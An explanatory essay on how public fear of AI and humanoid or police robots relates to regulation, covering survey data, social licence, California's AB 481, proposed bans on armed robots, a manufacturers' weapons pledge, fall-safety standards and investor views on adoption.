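Some people who tell pollsters they worry about robots may actually be worried about AI. The best series of American surveys on AI comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which has repeatedly asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned.

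| Survey | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% |
| December 2022 | 38% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% |
| August 2024 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 50% |
| June 2026 | 52% |

Americans' concern about AI rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, as millions of people tried ChatGPT, and has barely changed since. The 2021 question had slightly different wording. Humanoids improved enormously between 2023 and 2026, so the later figures should have risen if videos of running and fighting robots had made Americans more afraid of AI in general.

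Yearly surveys about AI could miss a rise in fear of humanoids, because people may answer them without thinking of robots. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 US adults in February what technology first came to mind when they thought about AI, chatbots were the most common answer, and only about one in ten people mentioned robots or science fiction. No comparable yearly series on humanoids appears to exist, so it is unclear whether fear of them jumped in 2023, rose gradually later or didn't change.

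Attitudes toward AI and robots appear to be related. Fortune (2026) cites a Pew survey in which about 28% of people in Japan were anxious about AI, compared with 50% in the United States. In Hexagon's survey, Japanese adults were also less worried than Americans about robots. Both technologies raise fears about jobs. According to Pew, the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026.

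Unease about robots can't just be a by-product of the chatbot boom, because Europeans had been growing less positive about robots for years before ChatGPT was released. Age differences also suggest that attitudes to robots and to AI are separate. Nearly half of Americans aged 18 to 29 think AI does more harm than good, a larger share than among adults overall. Yet in YouGov's poll, the youngest adults were the keenest on household robots, with twice as much interest as people over 55. The questions differ, and a poll about chores may draw out people's most favorable views of robots. Still, young adults can want a robot to do their laundry and also resent AI for making it harder to find a job.

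## How public reactions affect permission and regulation

Public unease about robots changes where they can go only if someone who can refuse them, such as a city council, a manufacturer or a building's staff, acts on it. Governments also restrict robots for reasons that have little to do with public opinion, so a rule that follows an outcry may not result from it.

### Where the idea of social license comes from

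The idea of social license became popular in mining, which had a terrible reputation in the 1990s. A 1996 US poll ranked it last in popularity among 24 industries, behind tobacco. The same year, a mine that the Canadian company Placer Dome operated in the Philippines caused an environmental disaster. Jim Cooney of Placer Dome used the phrase "social licence to operate" at a World Bank conference in March 1997. According to Breakey (2023), in *The Social Licence to Operate*, Cooney was describing the practical risk that a mine with all its permits and the government's support could still lose a lot of money if local people disrupted it.

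Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’*, found earlier uses of the phrase than Cooney's, although Cooney often gets credit for inventing it. In August 1996, for example, the head of National Australia Bank said that Australian banks had only a tenuous hold on their social licence to operate. He thought the licence depended on trust, reputation and whether people believed banks benefited communities.

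Moffat and Zhang (2014) surveyed an Australian mining region over time to study what earns acceptance. Trust in the mining company was crucial, and it depended on how people rated their contact with the company's staff, how fairly they thought the staff treated them, and how much the mine strained local social infrastructure.

If robots are like mines in this respect, meeting a robot's operator may matter more than meeting the robot. In that case, Seattle's police, who would not explain why they needed a second Spot, might be risking more than a department that has a more menacing robot but answers questions better. The comparison is loose, though, because a mine can affect a town for decades, while a pedestrian may pass a robot in ten seconds.

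Even without a law, a few people can sometimes block the use of a robot. In *Into the Wild*, Ashkenazi, Skantze and colleagues (2025) wanted to put a social robot in a student services centre and in a drop-in service for refugees and asylum seekers. They repeatedly failed to get approval because the people involved objected, and could run their studies only after earning the staff's trust.

Critics object that social license is too vague to be useful. Breakey lists several questions without agreed answers, including whose acceptance counts, how widespread it must be, and what a government should do when a company loses its social license. For Digidog, the relevant community could have been the tenants of one public housing block, all New Yorkers, or everyone who had seen the video. Police could have had the support of one of these groups but not another.

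Companies can also fake social license. Breakey describes firms that hold a town-hall meeting, mention a certificate and announce that the community supports them. Activists, by mistake or on purpose, can treat a noisy minority as the whole community. New industries are especially vulnerable to this because people are already used to the old ones. Cities rarely argue for weeks about buying a police car, for example, even though police cars hurt far more people than police robots do, partly because there are far more cars.

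Breakey also discusses the philosopher Tim Dare's argument that community acceptance is one consideration among several and can't settle whether a practice should be allowed. This seems right, since the public might accept a robot that is likely to fall on people or reject one that would save lives.

Specific rules are easier to study than social license in general. If fear caused a rule, people must have been afraid before anyone proposed it, and the rule should address what they were afraid of. The case that fear caused the rule is stronger if the people who made it cited public reaction as a reason, and weaker if they had another motive that would have been enough for them to adopt it.

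### California's law on police equipment

California's AB 481, which took effect in 2022, gives residents a formal chance to object to a police robot. It requires police to get approval from their governing body, usually a city council or county board, for what the law calls "military equipment", though much of it never belonged to an army. The California Department of Justice's *Guidance for Preparing Assembly Bill 481 "Military Equipment" Use Policies* (2024) lists fifteen categories, the first of which is unmanned, remotely piloted vehicles that fly or move on the ground. The vehicles don't need to carry weapons, so the category can include an unarmed robot dog.

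Police must publish a proposed policy at least 30 days before a public hearing. It has to state what each model can do, what it costs, what officers may use it for and who will oversee them. The council can approve it only if it finds that:

- no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians as safe;
- the policy will protect the public's welfare, safety and rights;
- any equipment the police are buying is reasonably cost-effective;
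- the police have followed their earlier policy, or have corrected any violations.

The police must get approval before they apply for a grant, borrow equipment or accept a gift, so even a free robot dog, like the one Los Angeles accepted in 2023, needs a vote. Afterwards they must report every year on how they used each model, what it cost and what complaints they received, and hold a public meeting within 30 days of the report. If the equipment hasn't met the law's standards, the council must either refuse to renew its approval or require changes.

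None of the four findings concerns public fear of the equipment. A resident who tells the council that Spot terrifies her doesn't give it a separate legal ground for refusal, though she may persuade members that the robot is bad for public welfare. Someone could also argue that a fully autonomous patrol robot isn't "remotely piloted" and so doesn't count. A council could close this gap by using the fifteenth category, which lets it add any equipment it thinks needs more oversight.

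There is little evidence that fear of robots produced AB 481, although the timing fits. LegiScan's *CA AB481* (2021) shows that the Assembly passed the final version by 48 votes to 25 and the Senate by 24 to 11 in September 2021. New York had given up Digidog five months earlier. The law lists robots alongside armoured vehicles, tear gas and .50-calibre rifles. Worry about police militarisation explains that list much better than fear of robots does, and California would probably have passed the law even if robot dogs did not exist.

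The law has made public reactions more powerful. San Francisco's police had to ask for permission to use robots to kill, which gave people a decision to protest against. *Regulating Police Robots*, by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, describes the Board of Supervisors' reversal of its approval as a response to public backlash. Police in Oakland also sought permission for armed robots in 2022, then dropped the plan. Without a duty to ask, a department could have adopted such a policy before most residents had heard of it.

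AB 481 remains in force, but an amendment signed in September 2024 changed its definition of military equipment, according to LAPD's *Assembly Bill 481* page. Another bill from the same legislative session, reproduced by Legiplex, would have limited the definition's first category to weaponized vehicles, so police would not have needed approval for an unarmed Spot. The state's October 2024 guidance still included unarmed vehicles.

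Police don't always comply with the reporting rules. *California K-12 schools with military-style rifles don't always disclose them* (Huss, 2026) found that the nine school districts with military-grade weapons had not been filing the annual reports. LAist's *California colleges reveal their military weapons stockade after CalMatters investigation* (2026) reported similar failures at some colleges. Neither investigation was about robots, but residents are unlikely to react to a police robot if the police never publish the report that lists it.

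### Bills against armed robots

In March 2021, while New York's police still had the robot dog Digidog, two city council members introduced a bill against armed police robots. Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) links the bill to an outcry on social media over the robot dog. The bill was fifteen lines long, according to Wood in *A New York City Councilmember has proposed the first bill*. It would have barred the police from using or threatening to use an armed robot, and from using any robot in a way substantially likely to kill or seriously injure someone.

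The Digidog case is good evidence that a public reaction can lead to a proposed law, because the outcry came before the bill and the bill applied to the same police department. But the bill would have banned armed robots, and Digidog was unarmed. People had complained about its cost, its cameras and its presence in public housing, all of which would have remained legal. The bill's sponsors may have been looking ahead to what police might do next, or a ban on armed robots may have been easier to support than a limit on patrols. The bill did not become law.

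State lawmakers have proposed several other bans, which differ mainly in whether they apply to the police:

| Bill | What it would prohibit | Position of the police |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, 2023 | Making, selling or using robots with mounted weapons; using robots to threaten or restrain people | Exception for bomb squads |
| New York State, 2025 | Civilians weaponizing robots | Exempt |
| Montana | Weaponized robots | Included in the ban |

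Gizmodo's *Massachusetts Wants to Ban Gun-Wielding Robots* and Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* describe these proposals. The Massachusetts bill would also require police to get a warrant before sending a robot onto private property, except in an emergency, and to make information about their robots available as public records. The ACLU of Massachusetts says these requirements are meant to "assure public confidence" in how police use the technology. This is direct evidence that the bill's supporters considered public reactions, though they also argued that armed robots are dangerous in themselves.

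As of late 2026, these efforts had produced very little protection against armed police robots. Guariglia (2026) wrote on 30 November in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that Americans had no laws protecting them from police use of armed drones and robots. This slightly overstates the problem, since North Dakota banned lethal weapons on police drones in 2015, but there is no general ban. New York State's bill wouldn't change this even if it passed, because it exempts the police.

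Guariglia works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that wants such a ban. In June, Guariglia (2026) had warned in *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones* that lawmakers had "precious little time". One of the group's worries is that manufacturers' attitudes are changing. EFF reports that the chief executive of Skydio, a major supplier of police drones, said the company had "gotten some things wrong" in its earlier statements about letting the military arm its drones.

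Supporters of police robots also have a reason to want regulation. The Policing Project, a research group at New York University's law school, argues that if police arm robots without regulation and someone gets hurt, the backlash could extend to unarmed robots, including those that search for missing people. A ban on weapons might therefore make it easier for a city to keep an unarmed robot such as Spot.

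*Robot Dogs for Surveillance and Policing* (Pusic and Garon, 2024), a University of Michigan report, recommends a ban on armed robot dogs, a federal law on how companies develop robot dogs and what people may use them for, and more local laws that give communities control over police surveillance. The American Civil Liberties Union began campaigning for such laws in 2016. By 2024, 23 places with a combined population of about 17.7 million had adopted them.

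The third recommendation addresses the complaints about Digidog more directly than a weapons ban would, because it covers what an unarmed robot records. But disclosure laws depend on enforcement. New York passed one in 2020, by 44 votes to 6, before police deployed Digidog in the Bronx. When the robot returned in 2023, the Legal Aid Society accused the city of failing to disclose properly how police would use it and asked for an investigation.

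Pusic and Garon also think cost alone is a strong reason for cities to limit their use of robot dogs, since hostage situations and bomb scares are rare. A council that agreed could refuse to buy a robot even if nobody feared it.

### The manufacturers' pledge

In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree promised not to put weapons on their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" and not to support others who do. Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, said he was concerned about people who had publicised "makeshift efforts" to arm robots that anyone could buy.

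Fear probably had more influence on this pledge than on AB 481. In their open letter, the companies warned that weaponized robots would damage public trust in the technology, which comes close to admitting that they wanted to prevent fear of their products. This motive is hard to separate from their commercial one, because a company that hopes to sell robots to warehouses and hospitals loses money if people associate its robots with guns.

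The pledge has serious limits. It is voluntary, so it doesn't bind companies that never signed, such as Ghost Robotics, which built a rifle-carrying robot dog and marketed it to the military, according to the ACLU of Florida. Pusic and Garon note that it also doesn't mention other types of robot, so a signatory could build one specially for combat.

The signatories do not appear to have formally withdrawn the pledge. But Boston Dynamics considered a deal involving flash-bang grenades in 2026 and dropped it only after employees objected. The deal may or may not have broken the pledge, but the pledge alone evidently did not stop managers from considering it. A company without a pledge can easily leave itself free to resume work it has paused. Axon, which makes Tasers, announced Taser-equipped drones in 2022 and then paused the work, but Isaacs and colleagues say it made clear that it might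 still pursue the idea.

### Safety standards for robots that fall over

The usual way to make a dangerous machine safe in an emergency is to cut its power, but this can make a two-legged robot more dangerous because it needs its motors to stay upright. Engineers would face this problem even if everyone liked humanoids. Michele Silva, of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore, told the Wall Street Journal that a humanoid whose power is cut "can fall over and crush you", according to Humanoid.guide.

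For now, companies can avoid the problem by keeping people away from the robots. Agility's humanoids work inside a Plexiglas cage at a car parts factory. But a cage removes much of the reason for buying a humanoid, which is that it can work in places built for people. To use one outside a cage, a manufacturer would have to show that the robot can sit down safely before losing power, or detect people and fall away from them.

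Lemaignan and colleagues argued in March 2026 that existing standards for mobile and industrial robots do not adequately cover falls and loss of balance. They want standards specific to humanoids and a safety assessment of each use. A robot safe enough to carry boxes in a warehouse might not be safe enough to help someone out of bed. They also point out that training a robot's control software on safe examples doesn't guarantee safe behaviour in new situations.

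In 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was developing ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to keep their balance. China's industry ministry set up a committee on humanoid standards the same year. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is due to apply from January 2027. It covers machinery in general, so it doesn't replace a detailed standard on how a humanoid should fall.

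Public fear does not explain any of these measures well. The European Commission proposed its regulation in 2021, when hardly anyone could buy a humanoid. The ISO project covers industrial robots, which most people never encounter. Balancing robots would need a standard even if no one had seen videos of accidents, because a heavy machine can fall on a worker. The videos may still have added some urgency.

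China's standards also serve its industrial policy. According to Lemaignan and colleagues, the ministry announced in 2023 that it wanted two or three Chinese companies to be world leaders in humanoids by 2025. Common standards can help such companies sell more robots, so a government may write them because it is enthusiastic about the technology.

Rivalry between countries can also restrict robots. The US import ban of July 2026, which cited national security, may keep more humanoids off American streets than any city council has. Making Unitree's robots look friendlier would not address the security concern, because they would still be foreign. Because of its timing, the ban could be mistaken for a reaction to that summer's alarming videos.

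### Whether people fear the right robots

Rules that respond to fear work better if people are afraid of things that can hurt them. Falls are a good test because the danger depends heavily on a robot's size. Suppose a robot of mass *m* and height *L* topples like a stiff, uniform pole, starting from upright. The top of its head hits the ground at speed *v*, and the fall releases energy *E*:

$$v = \sqrt{3gL}, \qquad E = \tfrac{1}{2}mgL$$

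Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. This gives a head speed at landing of about 7.5 metres per second and a fall energy of about 840 joules for the 90-kilogram Atlas, compared with about 6.2 metres per second and 230 joules for the 35-kilogram Unitree G1. The speeds are similar, but Atlas's fall would release nearly four times as much energy. These figures are only a rough comparison because real robots bend their knees, crumple or catch themselves.

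People's fears partly match this danger. The South Koreans who were warier of a humanoid than of a small wheeled robot had reason to be, because the humanoid was more likely to fall on them. Security researchers have published flaws that could let attackers take over some commercial robots, so the worries about hacking that people reported to Hexagon were also reasonable.

In other ways, fear doesn't match the danger. A robot dog seems safer on a leash, though it weighs the same. A lifelike head on a machine body is eerie, but a blank head of the same weight would hurt just as much if it hit someone. People can also fear a robot too little. Lemaignan and colleagues warn that people who overestimate a humanoid's understanding may stand too close to it or wait too long to intervene when it malfunctions.

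Few humanoids have worked among the public, so the lack of known serious injuries doesn't settle how dangerous they are. Suppose 10,000 humanoids worked around people for a year and seriously injured nobody. The true rate could still be as high as three serious injuries per 10,000 robots a year, by a standard statistical rule. Morgan Stanley expects companies to ship 446,000 humanoids in 2030, and at that rate they would seriously injure about 130 people a year. The actual rate might be far lower, but manufacturers don't yet have the evidence to show it.

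Fear therefore seems more useful for drawing attention to a type of danger than for judging how serious it is. If residents worry about a robot falling, the council should take the worry seriously, then ask an engineer how likely a fall is and how badly the robot could injure a child it landed on.

### The "PR problem"

Some investors think public attitudes are already slowing the adoption of humanoids. ChinaTechNews' *Is humanoid robots' 'PR problem' the main barrier to their adoption?* (2026) reported in July that the bank Morgan Stanley had become less enthusiastic about humanoids, and that its analysts thought technical challenges might not be the only barrier.

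The bank's own survey suggests that technical and financial problems matter more, at least for Chinese companies. The bank asked 94 executives in manufacturing, industry and services about humanoids, and *摩根士丹利发布最新人形机器人调查* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported the results in November. Only 18% of potential buyers were satisfied with how current humanoids perform. Asked about priorities, 85% named reliability and safety, 83% functionality and 80% return on investment. On average, companies had put back their expected date for using humanoids by about a year.

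Price seems to be a growing obstacle. In 2026, 72% of executives thought a humanoid made economic sense only below 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), up from 53% in 2025. That increase is probably too large to be due to chance, even in a small survey. Satisfaction fell by five points, and the share of companies likely to adopt humanoids within three years rose by two points to 64%, but with 94 respondents, both changes could be due to chance.

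The survey doesn't rule out a PR problem. The reported results don't cover frightened customers or staff, and factory managers have less reason to worry about them than restaurant owners do. Some executives who chose "reliability and safety" may also have been thinking of bad publicity. Employers in Britain, where the public is warier of robot colleagues, might answer differently.

Even where public image is a real obstacle, publicity may not solve the problem. If people distrust humanoids because they have seen them fall over and kick children, their bad image comes partly from bad performance. The Wall Street Journal's examples also included a robot that danced uncontrollably in a restaurant. A restaurant owner who saw that clip would have good reason to wait for a better robot, even if she also saw a charming advertisement.

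### Making people comfortable or giving them reasons to trust

Many robot makers and researchers treat fear as an obstacle to overcome. *On Robot Acceptance and Trust* (Haring, 2023) notes that researchers have called acceptance critical to using social robots on a large scale. The usual remedies are contact with robots and friendly design. CNET's *Biggest Problems Humanoid Robots Face in 2026* also recommends letting the public meet the robots, but adds that trust means little if the robots can't do the job.

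A good argument for this approach is that some fears are mistaken and can deprive people of real benefits. If a disabled man refuses a safe robot that could help him dress because he thinks it might rebel, he loses some independence without being any safer. Driving Spot for a few minutes, or watching it get stuck on a doormat, might correct his idea of what it can do.

Civil liberties groups worry about what happens once people are comfortable with police robots. EFF describes "mission creep", in which police get equipment for extreme situations and gradually use it in ordinary ones, as when military-grade drones flew over protests. Residents who have petted a robot dog at a community fair may object less when it starts patrolling their street, though liking it doesn't reduce what its cameras record.

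A friendly humanoid makes data collection harder to notice. Lemaignan and colleagues point out that when it turns its head to follow someone, it may be making eye contact and collecting data at the same time. A person who chats with it hasn't necessarily agreed to be recorded. The researchers call this a "consent illusion" and want robots to make it obvious when their sensors are on.

Campaigners can also exploit people's feelings. The technology programme director at the ACLU of Massachusetts promoted the state's bill by referring to Hollywood's "dystopian future filled with robotic violence". The bill may be a good idea, but films such as *The Terminator* teach its supporters little about police robots.

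A third position is that designers should aim for trust that matches what a robot has shown it can do, rather than as much trust as possible. Lemaignan and colleagues take this view and warn against machines that are "trust-inducing rather than trustworthy". On this view, a nervous bystander is sensible to keep her distance from an untested humanoid, and a cute face that draws her closer makes her less safe.

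The approaches differ in whether they would work equally well for a bad robot. A smile, a nickname and a free afternoon at a shopping mall would make people more comfortable with a robot whether or not it was reliable. Independent fall tests, a public record of what the police used the robot for, and a stop button that bystanders can reach would do much less to make people comfortable with a dangerous robot or a dishonest operator.

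Trustworthiness alone isn't enough. Most people can't judge a fall test, so they need someone they trust to judge it for them, and even a robot with an excellent safety record can look terrifying in a dark alley. Friendly design helps with that fear, provided the robot has already proved as trustworthy as it looks. But it doesn't help a tenant who objects to the police filming her corridor, because she wants a limit on what the police can do.
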